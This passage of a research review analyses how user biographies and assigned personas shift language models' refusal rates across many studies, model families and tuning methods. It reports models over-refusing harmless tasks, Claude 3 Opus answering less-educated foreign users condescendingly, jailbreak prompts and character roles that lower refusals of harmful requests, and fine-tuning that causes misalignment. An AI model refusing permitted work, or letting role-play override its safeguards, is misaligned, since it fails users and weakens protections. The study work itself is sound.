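Poole-Dayan and colleagues, whose study opened the first section, used 1,817 harmless quiz questions instead of borderline requests. The three models they tested, all from the same period, differed considerably in their results for less-educated foreign users.

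| Model | No biography | Less-educated foreign user | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.61% | 10.9% | +1.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.95% | 1.83% | −0.1 |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% | −1.8 |

GPT-4 has the largest change in log-odds, but this means very little because its rates correspond to only three or four refusals per 1,817 questions without a biography and fewer than one with it. Claude's change is large and well measured. The questions it refused to answer for less-educated users from Iran or Russia included ones about nuclear power, anatomy, women's health and the 9/11 attacks. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues examined refusals by hand, they also found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's responses to less-educated users.

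The biographies may have exaggerated the effect. Language models wrote most of them, and some were caricatures of uneducated people. A real user with little schooling would rarely introduce themselves that way before asking a science question.

### Agents that know something about the user

*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* covers newer models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools. Each of eight models received 176 harmful tasks and their harmless counterparts. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task. In another, it began with a short biography of the user, a project coordinator who enjoys reading and films. The third added one sentence to the biography, saying that the user had a mental health condition.

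The harmful tasks also had a version with a jailbreak, which is text meant to suppress refusals. The table compares refusals with no biography and with the full biography for one model from each developer.

| Model | Harmless tasks | Harmful tasks | Harmful tasks with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% → 46.0% | 94.3% → 95.5% | 91.5% → 97.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.4% → 15.9% | 48.9% → 59.1% | 56.8% → 56.2% |
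| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0% → 1.1% | 35.2% → 43.2% | 26.7% → 40.9% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 (open-weight) | 0.6% → 0.0% | 47.7% → 61.9% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

Most of the changes in refusal rates are increases, but the tasks affected differ by model. Opus 4.5 became much more likely to refuse harmless tasks, while DeepSeek 3.2's refusal rate changed only on harmful tasks without a jailbreak. GPT-5 mini refused less often with the full biography when the prompt included a jailbreak (64.8% compared with 70.5%), but this difference was not statistically significant.

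The results are better evidence for an effect of adding a biography than for an effect of disclosing a mental health condition. DeepSeek's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from 47.7% to 56.8% with the ordinary biography, and then to 61.9% with the disclosure. The disclosure had no significant additional effect on refusals in any model after correction for multiple tests. The experiment also lacked a control with unrelated text of the same length, so some of the change may come from having any text before the task.

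The biography also changed the agents' work more than their refusal rates show. GPT-5.2's average score on harmless tasks fell clearly, from 62.3% to 51.9%, while its refusal rate rose by 4.5 points, which was not a significant increase. It seems to have done some tasks less well without refusing them.

### Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on two scales

The jailbreak results show why a ranking of persona sensitivity needs a stated scale.

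| Model | No biography | Full biography | Change in percentage points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.5% | 97.2% | +5.7 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.7% | 40.9% | +14.2 | +0.6 |

Adding a biography lowered Gemini's compliance from 73.3% to 59.1%, a drop of about a fifth, and Opus's from 8.5% to 2.8%, a drop of about two-thirds. Gemini changed more than twice as much in percentage points, but Opus changed almost twice as much in log-odds because it already refused nearly everything without a biography.

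The biography therefore blocked more extra tasks in Gemini, but the persona shift b was larger in Opus.

However, the order in log-odds is uncertain. Opus's change consists of ten additional refusals out of 176. If we treat the replies as independent, the standard error of the shift is about 0.5 for Opus and 0.2 for Gemini, so the difference between their shifts could be due to chance. The shift in log-odds cannot be calculated for DeepSeek, which never refused a task with the jailbreak, or for Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused every task with the full biography.

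### Assigned personas and uneven refusals

In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) assigned seven models each of 162 personas, such as a dentist or a dictator, and had them answer quiz questions, complete attitude questionnaires and rate offensive tweets. The controls were "a helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it, which are needed because any change of wording can affect a model's answers, even if the meaning stays the same.

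Some of the differences were hard to justify. Gemma 7B refused 28.73% of the time as a "black person" and 3.00% as an "african-american person". On the attitude questionnaires, GPT-4 refused 22.82% of the time as the socialist Rosa Luxemburg and 97.85% of the time as the far-right politician Jörg Haider. Its refusals to play Haider stated that it could not answer as a real person, a reason that would have applied equally to Luxemburg.

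Luz de Araujo and Roth called a model's refusals uneven within a persona category, such as religion or profession, if they varied more between the personas in that category than between paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". By this standard, GPT-4's refusals were uneven in four of twelve categories, and those of the open-weight Mistral 7B were uneven in all twelve.

This is some of the earliest evidence that a closed model might be less sensitive to personas than an open-weight one. But the measure is in percentage points, so models that rarely refuse tend to look less sensitive. It also allows more variation in models that react strongly to paraphrases. GPT-4's 75-point gap between two political figures shows that a model can be even-handed in most categories yet extremely sensitive in one.

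### Sixteen open-weight models on harmless tasks

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tested whether such results hold across models and tasks. They combined 15 personas, defined by gender, race, religion or disability, with three text classification tasks and nine prompt wordings. Because there were so many combinations, they drew a balanced random sample of between 30,000 and about 50,000 prompts per task and ran each prompt on all 16 models.

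Asking models to rate a text's offensiveness produced the most refusals, with average rates from 0% for Qwen2.5 32B to 87.36% for Llama 2 13B. The table shows how much of this was due to the personas. Its rates without a persona are the rates with one minus the reported increase.

| Model | No persona | With a persona | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 74.98% | 87.36% | +12.38 |
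| Llama 3 8B | 9.37% | 23.45% | +14.08 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 0.00% | 17.27% | +17.27 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.03% | 13.18% | +13.15 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.02% | 3.80% | +3.78 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00 |

Personas had practically no effect on six of the 16 models, which refused between 0% and 0.39% of prompts with a persona. In four others, personas raised refusal rates by 12 to 17 percentage points, but from very different baselines. Llama 2 13B refused most prompts even without a persona, while Qwen1.5 32B and Gemma 2 9B refused almost only when the prompt contained one.

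Even in those two models, the effect depended on how strictly the prompt limited the answer. A third of the prompts allowed a free reply, and the rest required a label and nothing else. Qwen1.5 32B refused 51.98% of the free-reply prompts, which is 17.3% of all prompts and accounts for its entire average refusal rate. Free-reply refusals also account for Gemma 2 9B's entire average of 13.2%. Both models therefore almost never refused when the prompt required a label, whatever the persona.

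Refusal rates were high for some majority personas as well as minority ones. Averaged over models and the two more sensitive tasks, the refusal rate was 14.67% for a Black persona and 12.34% for a white one, compared with 4.53% for a woman and 4.32% for a man. Any mention of race seems to have made some models more likely to refuse. Qwen1.5 32B instead refused most often for non-binary and transgender personas.

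### Whether earlier studies overestimated persona effects

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues think earlier studies overestimated how much personas affect refusal. Several of those studies used Llama 2, which refuses unusually often, and a researcher who tested only that model on a sensitive task could easily mistake its general caution for an effect of the persona. To compare the possible causes, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues measured how much knowing each factor changes the probability of refusal. The choice of model mattered most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording of the prompt.

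They also found that refusals declined in newer models. On the offensiveness task, the refusal rate fell from 87.36% in Llama 2 13B to 23.45% in Llama 3 8B and 6.12% in Llama 3.1 8B. But it rose in the Gemma family, from 0.19% in Gemma 7B to 13.18% in Gemma 2 9B, so newer models do not always respond less to personas.

The ranking of causes has two limitations. First, every prompt in that analysis contained a persona, so the ranking covers the effect of changing between the 15 personas but not the effect of adding one, which was the main cause of refusals in Gemma 2 9B. Second, the ranking depends on the sample. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0% to 87%, so the choice of model was almost bound to come first. A sample of models with similar refusal rates could give a different order.

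The results are good evidence that persona effects found in one model do not necessarily generalize to others, but they do not show that the effects are small in every model. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tested only small and medium-sized open-weight models, so the results do not cover closed models.

### Personas that make harmless tasks easier to accept

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found the opposite effect when repeating classic psychology experiments on language models. In one experiment, people divide points between two trivially different groups, such as those who prefer the painter Klee and those who prefer Kandinsky, and tend to favour their own group. The open-weight gpt-oss-120B often refused to take part.

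Bose gave the model an agreeable personality (warm and cooperative), a disagreeable one (sceptical and independent-minded), or none. Some prompts named the psychological experiment, while others presented it as a routine task. The table shows the refusal rates, each based on 160 replies.

| Basis of the groups and type of prompt | No persona | Agreeable | Disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painters, routine task | 14.4% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
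| Painters, experiment named | 23.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Coin flip, routine task | 19.4% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Coin flip, experiment named | 10.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

Both personalities reduced refusals in all four versions. In the second row, the reductions were about 2.5 and 2.8 in log-odds. The two personalities were near opposites, so agreeableness cannot explain the effect. Having any identity may have been enough, perhaps because a character, unlike an AI assistant, can have a group to favour. Bose notes that a persona with a name but no character traits would test this, but did not run that experiment. The result also comes from only one model and two personas.

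Researchers can easily miss refusals. In the same study, the software at first classified refusals as unreadable output because they contained curly apostrophes and the list of refusal phrases used straight ones.

### Speaking as a citizen or about one

Zahraei and colleagues asked models the same survey questions using three kinds of prompt. A neutral prompt asked the question directly, a persona prompt told the model to imagine being a citizen of a country, and a third-person prompt asked how an average citizen would answer. On the 29 sensitive questions, the average refusal rate across 26 models was 21.8% with the neutral prompt, 24.1% with the persona prompt and 17.6% with the third-person prompt.

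Asking a model to imagine being a citizen (the persona prompt) raised refusals slightly compared with the neutral prompt, while asking it to describe a citizen in the third person lowered them. In a regression that also accounts for the country and the sensitivity of the question, the log-odds of refusal were 0.79 lower with the third-person prompt than with the persona prompt, so the odds were roughly half as high. The persona effect also depended on language. When the prompt was in Arabic, Persian or Turkish instead of English, the refusal rate with a persona fell to about 16%.

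Little can be inferred about any one model from the 2.3-point rise between the neutral and persona prompts, because refusal rates varied far more between models, with a standard deviation of 26 points under the persona prompt. Errors by the automated judge may also have contributed to the rise, since some of the answers it mistook for refusals came from models that had dropped the persona and described themselves as an AI.

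### Assigned personas and hostile requests

*Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* is based on more than 1.4 million replies from Qwen-Turbo, Ernie 4.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and Hunyuan-Standard. Each model was given a persona and asked to say something about one of 240 social groups, with requests ranging from "say something good" to "say something toxic". The table shows how three kinds of simple persona changed refusal rates, compared with no persona.

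| Model | "A good person" | "A normal person" | Bad or hateful people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Turbo | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |
| Ernie 4.5 Turbo | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |
| DeepSeek-V3 | More | More | More |
| Hunyuan-Standard | Fewer | Fewer | More |

More detailed characters had similarly varied effects. Most lowered refusals in Qwen and Ernie, and ancient dictators had the strongest effect in Qwen. In DeepSeek, sportspeople raised refusals, while historical dictators lowered them or made little difference. Effects in Hunyuan were weaker overall. Where refusal rates differed significantly between male and female personas, models refused more often when playing a woman.

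Personas made DeepSeek refuse more often, but this did not mean it had become safer. The replies it did give became more toxic, according to an automated scoring tool, and for most kinds of persona the increase was larger than in the other three models.

The way the researchers counted refusals limits comparison with other studies. They asked for three replies to each prompt and recorded a refusal only if the model declined all three times. If a model refuses each time with independent probability p, the measured rate is p³. A persona that raises p from 30% to 50% would then raise the measured rate from 2.7% to 12.5%. The measured change in log-odds would be 1.64, nearly double the actual change of 0.85. The distortion is smaller if a model tends to respond the same way each time it gets a prompt. The classifier that detected refusals was also trained only on Qwen's replies, so it may have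 missed refusals that other models worded differently.

### Why personas raise refusals in some studies and lower them in others

A persona can change both how risky a request looks and how willing a model is to answer at a given level of risk, so the total shift in the refusal equation is

**b = aΔr − w**

Here Δr is the change in apparent risk, a is the steepness of the refusal curve, and w is the gain in willingness. Refusals rise if aΔr is larger than w and fall if it is smaller. Behavioural experiments measure only the total effect, so what follows is an interpretation of the results.

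Models seem to refuse harmless tasks more often when an assigned persona introduces a sensitive subject. Rating a text's offensiveness is an ordinary request, but asking how a Black person would rate it can look like asking for a stereotype. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found few such refusals when models judged whether one sentence followed from another, a task where race is irrelevant.

An assigned persona can lower refusals of harmless tasks when it removes a reason to decline. Without a persona, a model may refuse on the grounds that it has no opinions or belongs to no group. The personalities Bose assigned supplied a point of view. Zahraei and colleagues got a similar effect with third-person prompts, which replaced a request for an opinion with a question about what other people think.

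When a request is hostile, playing a character can justify output the model would otherwise refuse to produce, so w is positive. But a character such as "a hateful person" may also make the request look more dangerous. Which effect is larger could differ between models, which may be why the same personas lowered refusals in Qwen and raised them in DeepSeek.

User personas describe the user rather than give the model a role, so they affect refusals mainly by changing what the request appears to mean or who seems to be asking. In the experiments with agents, they mostly raised refusals. This fits Holmov and colleagues' finding that models already respond as if the user is benign, so a pleasant biography can do little to lower refusals further. But a user persona can lower refusals if it fits the request, as it did for political requests to GPT-3.5. Claims of expertise can also raise or lower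 refusals. In RefusalBench, describing the user as a credentialed researcher raised refusals in two Claude models and lowered them in DeepSeek R1.

A direct test would describe the same person once as the user and once as the model's own character, then give each model the same harmless and harmful requests. None of the experiments above did this, so differences between user and assigned personas could also come from the models, the tasks or the descriptions.

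### What the results say about open-weight and closed models

The effect of personas on refusal rates varies among both open-weight and closed models, so it does not depend only on whether a model's weights are public. Among open-weight models, personas raised Qwen1.5 32B's refusal rate on the offensiveness task by 17 points but did not raise Qwen2.5 32B's, although the same company developed both. Among closed models, the full biography raised Opus 4.5's refusal rate on harmless tasks by 18 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by about one point.

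Neither open-weight nor closed models were consistently more sensitive to personas in the studies that included both. Claude 3 Opus changed far more than Llama 3 8B in the quiz experiment, but GPT-4 had fewer uneven categories than Mistral 7B when researchers assigned the personas. In the experiment with agents, Opus 4.5 changed most on harmless tasks and DeepSeek 3.2 changed most on harmful ones.

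The DeepSeek result is the most direct evidence that an open-weight model can be more sensitive to personas than closed ones. DeepSeek's refusals of harmful tasks rose by 0.58 in log-odds, compared with an average of about 0.25 for the seven closed models, and it ranked first on both scales. But it was the only open-weight model in the experiment, and if openness made no difference, it would still have had a one-in-eight chance of ranking first. The standard error of its increase is about 0.2, so its lead over the next model, GPT-5.2 at 0.41, could be due to chance.

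Zahraei and colleagues' study has the opposite imbalance, with 24 open-weight models and only two closed ones, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5. Under the persona prompt, neither closed model refused sensitive questions more often than moderately sensitive ones, but the same was true of nine open-weight models, some of them base models. The comparison is also between kinds of question, so it doesn't show how much the persona changed refusals.

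A further problem is that the closed models' refusals may include those of a provider's filters, which can also process a biography. The Chinese comparison has the same problem because the researchers used all four models through providers' interfaces, even DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are public. DeepSeek's different response from the other three could be due to its training, the service or its lower refusal rate without a persona.

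These experiments therefore cannot show whether open-weight models are generally more, less or equally sensitive to personas compared with closed ones. A moderate difference could exist without appearing in panels that have only one or two models on one side and do not match them by size, age or developer.

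## Whether the origin of a model's tuning predicts its sensitivity to persona

Models from one developer tend to share training data, tuning methods and a provider's service, so any of these could explain why they respond alike to personas. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, compared six model families and inferred that pretraining mostly determines how far a persona moves a model's answers. Experiments that change only the tuning cast doubt on this, because they suggest that tuning can greatly change the size of a persona's effect, although the base model shapes which personas have one.

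### Moral ratings from 100 characters

Costa and colleagues gave 15 models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 30 questions about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each model answered on a scale from 0 to 5 while playing each of 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora. The researchers asked every question 10 times per character, which took 30,000 requests per model.

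For each character and question, let μ be the average of the ten ratings and σ their standard deviation. The study defines two measures:

**robustness = 1 / (average of σ over all characters and questions)**

**susceptibility = average over questions of the standard deviation of μ across characters**

Robustness measures how consistently a model answers as one character, and susceptibility measures how much its answers differ between characters. Suppose a model plays two characters and always answers 2 as one and 4 as the other. Its susceptibility is 1, and its robustness is infinite because σ is zero. If it instead answers 2 half the time and 4 the other half as each character, its susceptibility is zero and its robustness is about 1.

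| Family | Models | Robustness | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2 | 92–108 | 0.75 |
| Gemini | 2 | 10–28 | 0.81–1.04 |
| GPT | 5 | 10–14 | 0.66–0.83 |
| Llama | 2 | 4.4–4.6 | 0.67–0.71 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 3.3–4.1 | 0.70–0.79 |
| Grok | 2 | 3.3 | 0.77–0.92 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most robust model, had an average σ of about 0.009. It would get this average if one rating in ten were a point off for 3% of the combinations of character and question, and all its other ratings were identical. DeepSeek V3 would get its score of 3.3 if one rating in ten were a point off for nearly every combination.

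Model family explained 96.3% of the variance in the logarithm of robustness and 53.9% of the variance in susceptibility. Costa and colleagues attribute robustness to post-training because it differed sharply between families but not systematically with model size. They attribute susceptibility to pretraining because it varied little, with the highest score only 1.6 times the lowest, and did not differ significantly between families (p = 0.137). They argue that developers pretrain on similar text and that current tuning methods leave pretraining's effects on personas largely intact.

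### Why family does not identify the training stage

Only susceptibility measures persona sensitivity. Robustness measures how repeatable a model's answers are, and the two measures had almost no correlation across the 15 models (−0.03). The 96.3% figure therefore doesn't show whether family predicts persona sensitivity.

The 53.9% figure is also less impressive than it looks. If N models fall into k groups at random, the groups will on average explain this share of the variance:

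**expected share = (k − 1) / (N − 1)**

With 15 models in six families, family would explain 5/14 of the variance in susceptibility by chance alone, or about 36%. After adjusting for this, family explains roughly 28%. The result also depends heavily on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the highest score. Without it, the unadjusted share calculated from the published values is 44%, compared with 38% expected by chance.

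But the lack of a significant result does not show that family has no effect. With so few models, family would have to explain about 66% of the variance to reach p = 0.05 in a standard test, so a moderate effect could easily go undetected.

Even a clear family effect would not identify the stage of training responsible. A model's susceptibility could be broken down like this:

**susceptibility = average + pretraining effect + tuning effect + service effect + remainder**

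If all three effects are the same for every model in a family, comparing families shows only the sum of the effects. Each developer has its own pretraining data, so a strong pretraining effect could make families differ, just as tuning could. Small differences between families don't identify the training stage either, because developers could be pretraining their models in similar ways, tuning them in similar ways, or both.

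The contrast between the two measures also depends partly on how the researchers defined them. Robustness had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 152%, compared with 13% for susceptibility. But robustness is the reciprocal of σ, which exaggerates differences between models whose σ is close to zero. The coefficient of variation of σ is about 75%. The researchers also sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which makes replies nearly deterministic, and they found that differences in robustness grow as the temperature falls.

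Finally, the study measured ratings and excluded refusals. If a model did not give a valid rating for one or more questions as a particular character, the researchers dropped that character from the model's results. They had to do this to calculate susceptibility, but it removed the behaviour that would show how a persona affects refusal.

In a rough comparison, the four open-weight models, from DeepSeek and Meta, had an average susceptibility of 0.72, and the 11 closed models averaged 0.81. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and the comparison covers only moral ratings.

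### Changing the tuning and keeping the model

A more direct way to test the role of tuning is to tune copies of one model differently. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, did this with GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models, using the same questionnaire and characters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on secure code and another on insecure code, which is known to make models misbehave on unrelated tasks.

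Fine-tuning can change susceptibility a great deal. Training on insecure code raised it by 37% to 112%, and the largest increase exceeds the gap between the least and most susceptible of the 15 models in the earlier study. Pretraining cannot explain the increases, because each model had the same pretraining before and after.

Ordinary tuning may change susceptibility much less. Tuning two Qwen models on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, with gentler training settings, raised their susceptibility by only 4% to 16%. Tuning them on good medical advice lowered it by 2% in one model and 13% in the other. Some of these changes are small relative to their standard errors.

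Higher susceptibility also did not mean the models played their characters better. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the lowest or highest rating 73% of the time, up from 19%. More extreme ratings can push characters' averages apart, even as the model loses the ability to express finer differences between them.

*PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion from a similar comparison of model families. The researchers gave models maths problems under 16 personas and measured stability as the worst persona's accuracy divided by the best persona's. Qwen3 models were more stable than Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, which the researchers attributed to post-training, particularly RLVR. This comparison has the same weakness as the moral questionnaire study, because the families also differ in pretraining.

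Their controlled experiment is more informative. They used different methods to train copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same school maths problems, then tested the copies on MATH500, a harder set.

| Further training | Average accuracy | Persona stability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 0.619 |
| SFT, no personas | 34.6% | 0.805 |
| SFT with personas, ordinary answers | 34.2% | 0.880 |
| SFT with personas, answers in character | 37.4% | 0.591 |
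| RLVR, no personas | 46.8% | 0.675 |
| RLVR with personas | 47.1% | 0.818 |

The models in the third and fourth rows had the same starting model, problems and training method, and differed only in the answers they were trained on. Training on ordinary answers taught the model to ignore the persona, with a stability of 0.880. Training on answers written in character taught it to respond to the persona, and stability fell to 0.591. Two developers who both use SFT could therefore produce models with very different persona sensitivity.

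RLVR's effect was less consistent. On easy programming problems, RLVR without personas slightly reduced stability, from 0.741 to 0.721. These scores measure accuracy and may not apply to refusals, but a developer could use the same technique to train a model to make the same decision on a request whatever the persona.

### Refusals across generations of a family

If the developer predicted how a model refuses, successive generations of that developer's models should behave alike. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues published refusal rates for 16 open-weight models, and their results for rating a text's offensiveness with a persona allow a rough test. We can compare how much of the variance in these rates is explained by the developer (Meta, Alibaba or Google) and how much by the generation (such as Llama 2 or Qwen2.5).

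| Models | Grouped by | Variance explained | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | Developer | 28% | 13% |
| All 16 | Generation | 98% | 53% |
| Without Llama 2 | Developer | 6% | 15% |
| Without Llama 2 | Generation | 70% | 54% |

Generation appears to matter almost as much for refusal here as family did for robustness, but mostly because both Llama 2 models refused nearly everything. Without them, the developer explains less of the variation than expected by chance, and the evidence for an effect of generation is weak. Knowing that Meta tuned a model therefore does little to predict how often it will refuse this task unless one also knows its generation. A new generation usually brings new pretraining as well as new tuning, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

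These are total refusal rates, and persona sensitivity does not necessarily change with them. Without a persona, Llama 3 8B refused far less often than Llama 2 13B, but adding a persona raised the log-odds of refusal by about 1.1 in Llama 3 8B and about 0.8 in Llama 2 13B. Meta had greatly raised the threshold t for this task without reducing the persona shift b.

Models in the same generation can also differ in sensitivity, as the Gemma 2 models did. Families differ in which personas trigger refusals. Across the two more sensitive tasks, the Llama 2, 3 and 3.1 models refused 48% of the time on average for a Black persona and 41% for a white one, while Qwen1.5 32B was most sensitive to personas defined by gender.

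Several recent Mistral models reportedly refuse far fewer harmful requests when playing a character, including models that otherwise refuse most such requests. This may be an example of a weakness that lasts across releases.

### Refusal directions and model lineage

A model made from another model keeps part of the original's refusal mechanism. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) calculated a refusal direction for each of six well-known models, averaged over the middle layers, and compared it with the directions of 76 models that other people had made from them. Each of the 76 most closely matched the model it was made from.

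| Change to the parent model | Cosine similarity with the parent |
|---|---|
| Lower numerical precision | 0.97–0.99 |
| Small added sets of weights (adapters) | 0.80–0.96 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.68–0.93 |
| Merging with another model | 0.67–0.79 |

The ranges cover seven parent models. Independently trained models had similarities close to zero.

This is strong evidence about the models' ancestry, but we can infer little from it about how they behave. Each model starts pretraining from different random parameters, so the same concept normally lies in a different direction in each one. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama 3.1 8B's activations, typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.01 or 0.02. Two independently trained models could therefore refuse exactly the same requests and still have unrelated refusal directions.

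Xu and Sheng scaled every direction to the same length, which discards information about how strongly the models separate harmful requests from harmless ones. So a parent and its derivative could have nearly the same direction but different thresholds. The derivatives also inherited their parents' pretraining and tuning together, so the matches cannot show whether pretraining or tuning produced the shared direction.

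### One base model with two tunings

Llama 3.1 8B allows a cleaner comparison because Meta tuned it into Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Allen Institute separately tuned it into Tulu 3 8B. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers both models in a study of how personas affect choices between two answers.

The researchers varied 57 attributes one at a time, such as age, occupation and tolerance of risk. For each question, they measured how much a change in the attribute moved the log-odds of choosing answer A over answer B. They then tested how well one model's persona effects predicted another's, after fitting a single multiplier to allow for differences in overall strength. The score is

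**Q² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σy²**

Here y is an actual persona effect, ŷ is the predicted effect, and the weights balance the attributes and questions. A score of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than predicting that personas have no effect.

| Effects used for prediction | Effects predicted | Q² |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | The same model with reworded prompts | 0.72 |
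| Tulu 3 | Llama 3.1 Instruct | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 base | Llama 3.1 Instruct | 0.64 |
| Another post-trained model (median of 42 comparisons) | — | 0.47 |

Tulu 3 predicted the persona effects in Meta's model almost as well as Meta's model itself did with reworded prompts, and much better than a typical model from another family did. Different organizations tuned the two models, so their shared base model is the most likely reason.

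The single multiplier obscures a difference in strength, though. Across the study's seven pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned model's persona effects were between 0.76 and 4.96 times as strong as the base model's. Some of this difference may arise because tuned models give more extreme probabilities in general. But persona sensitivity is the strength of these effects, so a base model could predict which attributes matter without predicting well how sensitive the tuned model is.

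SFT strengthened most persona effects in Olmo 3 but weakened the effects of gender in all three kinds of question. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the changes one tuning made to each attribute's effects could predict the changes another made. Even between Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct, those changes did not predict significantly better than a single multiplier for all attributes.

Studies of model internals suggest something similar. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), directions for character traits form early in Olmo 3's pretraining and can still steer the model after post-training. The study concludes that post-training mainly adjusts how strongly these traits appear, and that most of the suppression happens during DPO. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, however, DPO made Olmo 3's persona effects 1.8 times as strong. Both results may be right,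 since the first concerns traits the model displays when researchers alter its activations and the second concerns its choices when a prompt describes a person.

None of these experiments counted refusals. The closest evidence comes from Du and colleagues, who found that the base model's refusal direction affected an SFT-only version of Llama 3.1 8B much more than Meta's version. They suggest that Meta's use of DPO may have reduced an internal tendency to refuse. The study did not test personas, but if personas act partly through this direction, they could affect the two versions differently even though the versions have similar refusal rates.

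### One recipe on two base models

The opposite comparison keeps the tuning recipe and changes the base model. The Allen Institute used largely the same recipe for Tulu 3 and Olmo 2, which have different base models. Zhou and colleagues tested both after SFT. No other model in their study, including Tulu 3, predicted Olmo 2's persona effects with a Q² above 0.49, while Tulu 3 scored 0.70 with the model that shared its base.

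On this evidence, the pattern of persona effects is more alike in models that share a base model than in models that share a recipe. The comparison includes only one pair of each kind, and the recipes for Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 were not identical. Lu and colleagues controlled the recipe more tightly and measured refusals in their six-model experiment (see the section on pretraining), but they did not test personas.

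A full test would combine two base models with two recipes and measure the persona shift b in each of the four resulting models. Here is an invented set of results, in log-odds:

| | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Base model B | 1.1 | 1.6 |

Switching from recipe 1 to recipe 2 adds 0.5 with either base, and switching from base A to base B adds 0.6 with either recipe. Both the base and the recipe therefore help predict persona sensitivity. If the last value were 3.0 instead of 1.6, the effect of the recipe would depend heavily on the base, and a researcher would need to know the combination to predict sensitivity.

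Llama 3.1 Instruct, Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 could supply three of the four combinations of base model and tuning recipe. The fourth would be Olmo 2 tuned with Meta's recipe, which outsiders cannot reproduce exactly because Meta has not released its tuning data. Researchers could use two public recipes instead. They would need to train each combination several times, because random variation between training runs can change how many requests a model still refuses under a persona. They would also need to choose requests near all four models' refusal thresholds.

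### Written rules about who is asking

Some of the persona sensitivity in such a test would be intentional. Developers' published guidelines for model behavior include advice on claims that a model cannot check.

OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, told models to assume good intentions. In one of its examples, a user asks for tips on getting away with shoplifting, and the model declines. Another user claims to own a shop and asks which shoplifting methods to watch for, and the model lists them. OpenAI accepted that the claim might be false and the advice misused.

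Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude puts more emphasis on the range of people who might make a claim. Since Claude usually cannot verify who is asking, the constitution advises it to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best response for the whole group. Claude can give more latitude on maximum medication doses if there is good evidence that the user is a doctor, but it should remember that people sometimes claim such roles to get around its safeguards. It should decline the most dangerous requests even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, would cause harm.

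Both documents allow a claimed identity to change the answer, but Anthropic's approach implies that the size of the effect should depend on the potential harm. Suppose 2% of all senders have bad intentions, but only 1% of those who claim to be doctors do. That difference could justify answering a question about doses but not one about making a biological weapon, where 1% is still far too many. A model following this rule would have a persona shift close to zero for the most dangerous requests and a larger one for requests with moderate risks.

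Under the constitution, Claude should also be more cautious about claims that would unlock riskier behaviour than about claims that would make it more careful. Evidence that a user calls for more caution could therefore properly raise refusals more than equally strong evidence to the contrary lowers them.

A test of persona sensitivity could separate intended effects from unintended ones by sending each request twice, once with a relevant claim about the user and once with an irrelevant one. For a question about medication doses, the user might claim to be a nurse in one version and a fan of a particular football team in the other. A modest drop in refusals for the nurse would fit both companies' rules, whereas any consistent change for the football fan would be a side effect of training.
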